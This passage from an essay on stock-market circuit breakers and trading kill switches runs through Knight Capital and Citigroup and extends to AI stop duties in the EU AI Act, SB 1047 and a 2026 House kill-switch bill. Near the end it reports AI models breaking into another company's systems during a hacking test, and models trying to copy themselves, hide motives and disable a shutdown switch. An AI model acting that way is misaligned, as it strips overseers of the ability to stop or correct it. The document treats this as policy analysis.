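3. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $95, a limit state begins. It lasts up to 15 seconds, and people can still trade at $95.
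4. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within the 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues.
5. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies everywhere, and then reopens the stock.

The same steps apply in the other direction when the highest bid reaches $105. The bands for most smaller companies are 10 per cent, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

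The Limit Up-Limit Down bands move with the stock's average price. If that average drifts down to $97, the lower band moves to $92.15, so a stock that falls slowly can lose far more than 5 per cent in a day without a pause. The market-wide halt always depends on the total loss since the previous day's close, regardless of how fast prices fell.

If a stock's price fell only because buyers were briefly absent, some of them will probably buy the cheap shares during the 15-second wait and prevent a trading pause. Stocks entered this wait, called a limit state, 97,195 times in 2025. Only about 11 per cent of limit states led to a pause, but that was still 10,763 pauses, or about 43 each trading day. Roughly two thirds were in the stocks of smaller companies. The thousand or so large companies had about 0.4 pauses a day between them, or about one per company every ten years.

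### The failures behind the rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy which meant selling stock-index futures whenever prices fell. This protected an institution if it acted alone, but when many sold together they drove prices down and had to sell more. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers coordinated across the stock, options and futures markets.

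The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, approved the first circuit breaker rules in 1988. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which at the time meant falls of about 12 and 19 per cent. Share prices then rose so much that the triggers became far more sensitive without anyone choosing to change them, and by July 1996 the same point falls represented only 4.5 and 7 per cent.

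In 1997 the SEC approved higher triggers of 350 and 550 points, but these were still low. On 27 October that year, the Dow fell 350 points, or about 4.5 per cent, which set off the first market-wide halt. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and the Dow fell further to the 550-point trigger, which set off a second halt. The industry concluded that falls of this size did not justify a halt, which means both were false activations. In 1998 the SEC approved triggers of 10, 20 and 30 per cent instead.

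In the next failure, the market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading during a crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when traders were already nervous, one fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. The market dropped about 9 per cent, less than the 10 per cent needed to trigger a halt, and rebounded within minutes.

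Some individual stocks moved much further in this "flash crash". A few traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the crash, but a sale at a 59 per cent discount stood. Like Quoine's cancellation of B2C2's trades, these cancellations were human review after the event, and they left traders unsure which deals would stand.

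In 2012 the SEC approved the present triggers of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as the benchmark, and shortened the pauses to 15 minutes. It also approved Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced a simpler rule, adopted in June 2010, that paused a stock after its price had moved 10 per cent in five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger that pause, whereas Limit Up-Limit Down prevents such a trade from happening.

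On 24 August 2015 the new safeguard contributed to the disruption. Share prices fell sharply at the opening after Asian markets fell overnight. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks). Traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of the stocks it held were paused or had not yet opened. The price of one large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, although the index was down only about 5 per cent.

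One cause was how the rule set the day's first reference price. If a stock opened without a trade, the rule used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Suppose a stock closed at $100, and the next morning the best bid is $60 and the best offer is $100. The midpoint is $80, so a 10 per cent band allows trades only between $72 and $88, and a buyer willing to pay $97 cannot trade. The exchanges changed the rule to use the previous day's closing price instead, which gives a band from $90 to $110.

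The formula for the hospital's trigger requires knowing how much harm a wrongful action does and how much loss a correct one prevents. Nobody has reliable figures for either in a stock market. The exchanges and the SEC have instead adjusted the triggers after each failure, raising them after 1997 and lowering them after 2010. This method is crude, but because the triggers are public, everyone could see whether each one had been set too low or too high.

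### The case for halting a market

The case for a halt begins with the claim that prices can fall for reasons unrelated to value. The flash crash proves they can, since no news could have made a large company worth a penny a share at 2:45 and its usual price by 3:00. Portfolio insurance is another example, because the institutions using it sold in response to the fall itself and not to anything they had learned about the companies.

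Most large falls have some basis in news, and a trigger based only on prices cannot separate these from falls that have none. When the news is real, a halt deprives lenders of a sign that a company's credit is weakening, and buyers of a sign that they may find a bargain. Price bands restrict trading less than halts do, but in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), which concerns overnight trading, the exchanges accept that even bands may inhibit price discovery (the process by which trading reveals what a stock is worth). They consider the protection worth this drawback.

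Another argument for circuit breakers is that a pause gives buyers time to return and people time to exercise judgment. Computers can use up the available bids in seconds, well before a pension fund's managers can meet and decide to buy. The best evidence comes from the flash crash, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure eased and the price began to recover. The pause gave trading programs enough time to replenish their orders, though it was far too short for a committee to make a decision.

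A trading pause attracts buyers, but it also prevents people from selling. Suppose a fund owes its investors $50 million this afternoon and the market closes early after falling 20 per cent. The fund must sell whatever it still can, such as bonds or foreign shares, and the fall spreads to markets that had been calm. A trader who must repay a loan today is in the same position. Coordinating pauses across markets reduces this problem within one country, but American rules cannot stop people from selling shares in Tokyo.

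Supporters of circuit breakers say that a public rule is more predictable than an official's discretion. In October 1987 the leaders of the Hong Kong exchange closed it for the rest of the week. Investors could not have known beforehand that it would close, or for how long. When it reopened the following Monday, its main index fell by about a third. Investors in New York today know that the first pause will come when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and that it will last 15 minutes.

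A predictable trigger can help cause a halt. Suppose the index has fallen to 5,610, 30 points above the first trigger. Investors who must sell today may sell now rather than risk a halt. If many do, their selling pushes the index to 5,580 and causes the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect. An exchange could weaken it by keeping the trigger secret or adding a random element, but investors would then lose much of the certainty that made a rule better than discretion.

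### The magnet effect in theory and in China

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, presents a mathematical model in which the magnet effect arises without panic. Investors in the model disagree about a stock's prospects. While the market is open, optimists borrow money to buy shares from pessimists. The loans are manageable because an optimist can sell as soon as the price starts to fall.

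A halt removes that possibility. Sensible optimists don't want to carry debt through a closure in which the price could drop without limit, so they repay their loans before the market stops. They must sell shares to do this, and the price has to fall until the pessimists will buy them. Suppose optimists own 90 per cent of the money and value the share at $100, while pessimists value it at $90. The price in an open market would be close to $100, but at the moment of the halt it must be close to $90.

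Investors know this in advance, so the possibility of a halt affects prices earlier in the day. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers the share price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the trigger. That chance rises further as the price nears the trigger. The effect on volatility is strongest when the pessimists own only a small share of the wealth, because their view then matters very little until the halt, when it suddenly sets the price.

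The model shows how a halt could cause harm, but not how often this happens. It leaves out shortages of buyers and mechanical selling, the problems that halts are meant to solve. Its halt also lasts for the rest of the trading day, so it is closer to the American closure triggered by a 20 per cent fall than to a 15-minute pause.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index hit the 5 per cent trigger in the early afternoon, then reached 7 per cent within about ten minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it hit both triggers, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

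The two Chinese triggers were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American triggers. Anyone who still held shares after the first pause had good reason to expect a closure soon and to sell before it, as the magnet effect predicts.

However, the Chinese currency was also weakening that week, and a temporary ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices continued to fall later in January, after the circuit breaker was removed. So the rule probably sped up the declines on 4 and 7 January, but it can't have caused the whole fall. The episode is strong evidence against placing a full-day closure two percentage points beyond a pause, and weaker evidence against pauses in general.

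In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC suggested raising the first American trigger from 7 to 10 per cent, because selling in China had increased as the market's fall approached 7 per cent. The exchanges kept the trigger at 7 per cent, and the market reached it in 2020.

### Four halts in March 2020

The present American triggers had never operated before the pandemic. The MWCB Working Group and the SEC give these figures for the four halts:

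| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

The mechanism for halting trading worked. More than 9,000 stocks stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The markets cancelled about 5,000 options trades that were publicly reported after the halts began.

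It is much harder to say whether the halts calmed the market. The working group measured second-to-second changes in the quoted price of a typical stock. It compared the four days that had halts with two other periods: January 2020, when markets were quiet, and the remaining trading days between 24 February and 1 May. Prices were more volatile than usual on the four days, but after the halts, volatility fell or levelled off at about the rate for the other days between February and May. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it.

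The SEC found the evidence inconclusive on whether the halts calmed the market. Three of the halts happened within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to compare with trading afterward. Volatility is usually highest at the start of the day and then declines, so it might have declined just as much without a halt. Some stocks became more volatile after trading resumed. The group's findings also call for caution because the exchanges were assessing their own rule, with advisers from large trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu.

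The finding that the halts did little harm has better support. One worry was that a halt so soon after the opening would disrupt the auctions in which many shares change hands. The group found that the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions on the three mornings was close to that of a normal opening in January.

The group also concluded that the triggers had not produced a magnet effect, because the index kept falling after each pause and settled at levels unconnected with 7 or 13 per cent. This is weak evidence, since a magnet effect is a rush towards the trigger before it is reached, and the index could have rushed to 7 per cent and then kept falling because the news was terrible. On 16 March the index passed the trigger one second into the trading day, so there was no approach to study. The most useful observation may be from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 per cent and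 then turned back, so any magnet effect that day was too weak to pull it to 7 per cent.

The March halts did reveal a problem with coordination between the stock and futures markets. Stock-index futures trade through the night, and in March they could not fall more than 5 per cent before the stock market opened. They reached this limit before three of the four halts, so for hours investors knew that prices would open lower but not by how much. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has since widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent. It also now reopens these futures five minutes before stocks can resume trading after a pause, so that stock traders have a price to go by.

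### What happens after a single stock pauses

Market-wide halts are so rare that researchers can learn more from pauses in single stocks. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used detailed Nasdaq order data to study the pauses introduced after the flash crash. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group.

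The study found that pauses tended to break a stock's price trend and helped its price settle at an informative level, which supports half of the case for them. The other half is that pauses calm the market, but volatility increased after a pause, as did the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell. Traders also behaved differently beforehand when they expected a pause, so the rule had effects even when it was not triggered.

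Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared each halt with a period when a stock made a similar price move at the same time of day but kept trading. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 per cent higher than after the matched periods, and volatility was 50 to 115 per cent higher. Exchange officials chose when to call these halts, so they may have picked stocks that would have become more volatile anyway. That explanation is less likely to apply to automatic pauses, but Hautsch and Horvath also found more volatility after those.

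A pause stops trades at absurd prices and gives people time to find a better price. Regulators who defend pauses on these grounds are more accurate than those who say that pauses reduce volatility, which is their weakest effect. The price may move a lot after a pause, but since the flash crash, few people would object to a large jump if it took a stock from a penny back to $40.

### Halts and new rules in 2025 and 2026

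The S&P 500 fell 5.97 per cent on 4 April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, but no market-wide halt followed. It closed down 4.36 per cent on 5 November 2026. It fell again two weeks later, according to the Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026). None of the three falls reached the 7 per cent trigger.

South Korea's market pauses for 20 minutes when an index falls more than 8 per cent. On 6 November 2026, the morning after the American market fell, the main index, the KOSPI, hit that trigger three minutes into the trading day. Yonhap's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that it was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year.

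Korea also has a milder safeguard called a sidecar. If stock-index futures move 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, the exchange imposes a five-minute suspension of program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares at once. Ordinary investors can keep trading. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 sidecars on the main market and 32 on the secondary one by late September. The main market had 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis.

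Sidecars often failed to stop the decline. On 28 and 29 July, the market kept falling after a sidecar was triggered, and a full circuit breaker followed. According to *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026), critics argued that investors hurry to place orders as the trigger approaches (the magnet effect), and that unfilled orders pile up during the suspension and flood in when it ends. The economist Shin Se-don disagreed that the mechanism had failed and saw the falls as an inevitable correction after prices had risen too far.

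The Korean counts do not settle the dispute, because a violent market will produce many halts even if every halt helps. On 15 October the secondary market had a sidecar and then a circuit breaker, and closed more than 7 per cent down. The next day it rose so fast that it set off a sidecar for buying, as Yonhap's *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reported. The halt may have given investors time to reconsider, or the fall may have been excessive and due to reverse anyway. The counts do show that Korea's futures trigger, which dates from 2001, now trips on ordinary days in a turbulent year, a problem the American triggers also had in 1997.

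The main American change is overnight trading on exchanges. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that several exchanges would open from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026. Overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up 0.8 per cent of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few buyers, one large order can move a price a long way.

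The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider, fixed bands for these hours. The lower band is 20 per cent below the official close or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20 per cent above whichever is higher. If a stock closes at $100 and drops to $90 by 7:45, it can trade between $72 and $120 that night.

Trading does not pause automatically at night, because reopening after a pause requires an auction with enough buyers and sellers, and the exchanges did not expect to have enough overnight. Preset limits define which prices are too extreme, but a person at a stock's main exchange decides whether to halt trading in that stock. A halt lasts until the night session ends.

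The exchanges used data from a private overnight venue to estimate that the bands would at first affect about one stock or fund a day, and none in the S&P 500. They plan to replace the fixed bands with moving ones once they have studied real overnight trading in 2027.

### Public approval before the event

To adopt a circuit breaker, an American exchange must file a proposed rule with the SEC under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments. It can approve the rule only if it is consistent with the Act, which requires exchange rules to be designed to protect investors and support a free and open market, among other aims. For Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchanges file a joint plan, and the SEC must find the plan necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for similar purposes.

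Under this procedure, the deliberation happens before the emergency. The train's engineers in the earlier example also had years to think, but they did so inside a company, so a court would have to reconstruct their reasoning from documents and testimony. The SEC published its reasons for the 7 per cent trigger in an order that anyone could read before the next crash. A seller who cannot sell during a halt may have a real loss, but can hardly claim that the rule was a surprise. Whether the seller could sue the exchange is a separate question.

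Triggers can be set with little public input. The New York Stock Exchange applied in July 2021 to make the present triggers permanent, and the SEC approved them in March 2022 without receiving any comments. The overnight bands also drew no comments. The exchanges and their advisers did most of the analysis, and many of them earn money from trading.

The SEC's own review made more difference. The SEC questioned the 2021 proposal because its plan for testing the halts included no ongoing check on whether their design still made sense, and the exchange then added several duties. The exchanges must analyse any market-wide halt and report to the SEC within six months. They must also review the rule after a market fall of 5 per cent, even if no halt occurs, so the fall of April 2025 was large enough to require a review. Under a similar rule in the 1990s, the exchanges might have noticed the drift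 in the points-based triggers before the unnecessary halts of 1997.

The SEC approved the triggers although it thought the evidence on volatility was inconclusive. It relied on findings that the halts had worked as designed and had not appeared to harm the market, and on a promise of further review. This modest standard suits an action that usually lasts 15 minutes and causes financial losses rather than deaths.

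## Kill switches for trading systems and AI systems

A kill switch stops one system or one participant. Unlike a circuit breaker, it leaves the rest of the market open, and it can respond to more than prices. A firm can see things outsiders can't, such as whether its software is selling shares that no customer asked it to sell.

| Control | Whom it stops | Who operates it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
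| Circuit breaker | Everyone in the market | Nobody, once the rule is in force | Prices |
| Automatic limit | One firm, trader or program | Nobody, once the firm has set it | The size, price or number of orders |
| Button | One firm, trader or program | A person, usually at the firm | Whatever that person has noticed |

Unlike a kill button, which a person decides to press, an automatic limit is an automated defensive action because it blocks an order without anyone considering that order. The person pressing the button can take account of facts that no limit covers, but must first realise that something is wrong and know which system is causing it.

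### What the American and European rules require

The American rule relies mainly on automatic limits. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Before an order reaches the market, automated checks must block it if it would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

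The broker must keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control so that a customer cannot switch them off. However, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand over specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer, but only if the customer is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

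The rule lets each firm choose its own dollar limits, and the legal test is whether the firm's controls are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The firm must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

European law also requires a kill switch. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling all of them. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use several switches and procedures instead of one button, as long as a single decision can withdraw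 all orders or any subset.

Article 12 applies only to open orders, not completed trades. Cancelling open orders achieves little if a faulty program immediately sends new ones. Under other articles, the trading system must disable itself after a preset number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does.

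A trading venue must have a kill switch too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to cancel a member's open orders if the member asks because it cannot delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended trading.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm's software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

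The fault was years old. Knight's order router split each customer order, known as a parent order, into smaller orders that it sent to exchanges. A router feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

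In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg, old code that Knight meant to delete at the same time. Staff began installing the update in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

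When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and so kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completed orders but did not send that information to the router.

From the opening of trading, senior staff at Knight saw a very large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

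For the next 45 minutes, the router went on trading while technology staff looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because the flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15 a.m. The router had turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

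These positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second. A limit that low might also have tripped on days when nothing was wrong, because the account held several kinds of leftover trades. But even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have tripped in about 40 seconds, long before anyone could have found the fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some of one trading group's strategies.

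### The duties Knight breached

The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5 in several ways. Knight had no adequate check for mistaken orders as they left the router, and no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders automatically. It lacked proper procedures for installing code and an adequate written description of its controls. In its reviews, it had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

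Knight had also broken the general duty to maintain reasonably designed controls by giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, staff will naturally try to repair the system first, since disconnecting a large broker by mistake is expensive. Knight had also broken rules on short selling, because the router sold shares that Knight had not arranged to borrow and mislabelled the sales.

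The breach of Rule 15c3-5 began no later than 14 July 2011, more than a year before the accident. In this respect the rule resembles the English offence of setting a spring gun, which is complete once the trap is in place. Liability depends on how people set up the system, so a firm can break the rule without losing any money. In practice, regulators often learn of a bad control only when it fails.

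Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was less than 3 per cent of its trading loss. It also accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's view of what a reasonable design required. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

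### Citigroup on 2 May 2022

Unlike the software error at Knight, the mistake at Citigroup's London trading business was a person's, and some of the automatic limits worked. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates conduct in British financial markets, gives the times of the events.

At 08:54 on a bank holiday, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell about $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader checked the value in one field, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

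At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The warnings included hard blocks and soft blocks, and a trader can override only the soft ones. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders, and the trading system rejected another $7 billion. An algorithm began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small pieces, to spread the sales over the day.

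More automatic controls then suspended orders worth $163 billion. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The team covering the monitoring desk had 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but it was calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. At 09:07 the trader noticed a risk figure that made no sense, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. A second monitoring team sent an email about the orders at 09:31.

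The automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94 per cent of the mistaken order by value, while the monitoring teams stopped none of it. The button worked only because the trader who had made the mistake happened to find it. The trader was still faster than Knight's staff, taking about 14 minutes compared with their 45.

A hard block on the total value of a basket of shares would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had never installed one in London. It added one there, set at $4 billion, within two weeks of the error. The new limit would block a repeat of the same mistake, but not an order typed as $580 million instead of $58 million. A much lower limit would block that order too, but it would also block more of the large orders that clients intended.

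The pop-up failed for the opposite reason. A trader can learn very little from a list of 711 warnings about which ones matter, and someone who has often clicked past harmless warnings will probably do it again. A soft block therefore works more like advice than like a kill switch.

### The 2024 fines

The FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £27,766,200 for breaching Principle 2, which requires due skill, care and diligence, and Principle 3, which requires reasonable care to organise and control the business with adequate risk management. The firm had also broken rule MAR 7A.3.2, which requires its systems to prevent mistaken orders. One failure involved a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

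The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large financial firms, also fined Citigroup £33,880,000. According to its *Final Notice* (2024), Citigroup had broken three general rules, on care, risk management and organisation, and two specific rules on algorithmic trading, which require effective limits and proper testing and monitoring. The regulator considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

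A week later, the German regulator BaFin fined a sister company €12,975,000 under section 80(2) of the German Securities Trading Act for lacking effective trading limits and failing to prevent mistaken orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London, but Banking Dive reported that it was still responsible for the design of its trading system. A regulator might treat a hospital that buys its security software from a vendor similarly, though a negligence claim would depend more on what the hospital could have known.

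The regulators in these cases objected to missing limits, badly set limits and people who did not act on warnings, not to the lack of a cancel button.

### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

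The requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Whether an AI system's stop function is proportionate is a matter of judgment, whereas a regulator can quickly test compliance with Article 12 of the trading regulation by checking whether a firm can cancel its open orders. Article 14 also does not specify when anyone should use the stop function. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

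A stop button gives little protection against the first action of a very fast system. Someone might conceivably interrupt a hospital's security software if it takes two minutes to disconnect the drug-chart server. If the software takes a tenth of a second, the button can prevent only the next disconnection, so being able to reverse the first one matters more.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The delay makes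 some sense for Article 14, because a provider will want a standard that defines a safe state.

### Shutdown duties in American bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the best-known American attempt to impose a shutdown duty, never became law. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and all its derivatives (copies and modified versions) that the developer controlled.

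The bill addressed two problems that Knight's managers had neglected. It required a developer to describe in detail, in a written protocol, the conditions under which it would shut a model down. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. This would have let a second company stop the training if the developer could not or would not.

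Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 does not include a full-shutdown requirement like the one in the vetoed bill.

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require kill switches for AI. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to make certain companies maintain a technical means of shutting down their AI. According to the Office of Congressman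 Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), developers would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* lists events that could lead to an order, including loss of control, an AI that hides its abilities or evades shutdown, and conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.

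### Whether a stopped system is safe

Trading firms can stop more safely than most businesses, but stopping does not close their positions. When Knight's router stopped sending orders, the firm still held billions of dollars of shares whose prices were moving. The European trading regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading and to have a plan for managing open orders and positions afterward.

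Some AI systems have an obvious safe state. A chatbot can stop answering, which only leaves its user with an unanswered question. But stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave them split between two databases. Engineers can often design a safe stopping point, such as finishing the current record first, but they have to do it for each task, and a general-purpose model may be doing millions of different tasks when somebody shuts it down.

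Kill switches are especially awkward for defensive systems because switching one off leaves something undefended. The antivirus software at Ireland's Health Service Executive was in monitor mode, so it could not block the attacker's tools. Using a kill switch on defensive software leaves a whole network similarly exposed, and an attacker who could press the switch, or trick the operator into pressing it, would not need to defeat the software. The switch therefore needs at least as much protection as the system it controls.

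### Who is harmed by stopping

If a broker disconnects, its customers can usually trade through another, and the broker bears much of the cost. Many more people may depend on a single AI model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes the concern that businesses would lose a service they rely on if the government shut a model down after an incident they were not involved in.

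Partial stops are valuable because an operator who can only shut down everything will usually wait too long. Suppose a group of AI agents may be about to cause $100 million of damage, and shutting down the whole model would cost its users $90 million whether or not the danger was real. Under the trigger formula, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of the damage exceeds 90 per cent. If suspending only those agents would cost $1 million, it is worthwhile above 1 per cent.

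One strength of the House bill is that it allows for slowing down and suspension as well as full shutdown. But a developer can suspend the right agents only if it knows which ones are responsible for the problem. European trading firms have to be able to trace every order for this reason, and a similar duty for AI agents would probably help as much as the kill switch.

### Whether the switch can reach every copy

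Knight owned all eight of its servers, but its technician still missed one. Knight's orders also had to pass through exchanges, which could have refused them. An AI developer that runs a model only on its own computers, or on rented ones it controls, is in a similar position and can build a working kill switch.

Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy that the developer cannot shut down. SB 1047 therefore limited a full shutdown to models and derivatives under the developer's control. This made the duty possible to perform, but a developer could comply fully while a dangerous copy made from published or stolen weights kept running elsewhere.

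A model might also resist shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Under the House bill, evading shutdown is one of the events that can lead to a shutdown order, but by then the developer's own switch may already have failed. An order to cut the power or network connection at the data centre could still work, which is a good argument for giving the operators of computing clusters a switch, as the earlier version of SB 1047 did.

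### Who may press the button

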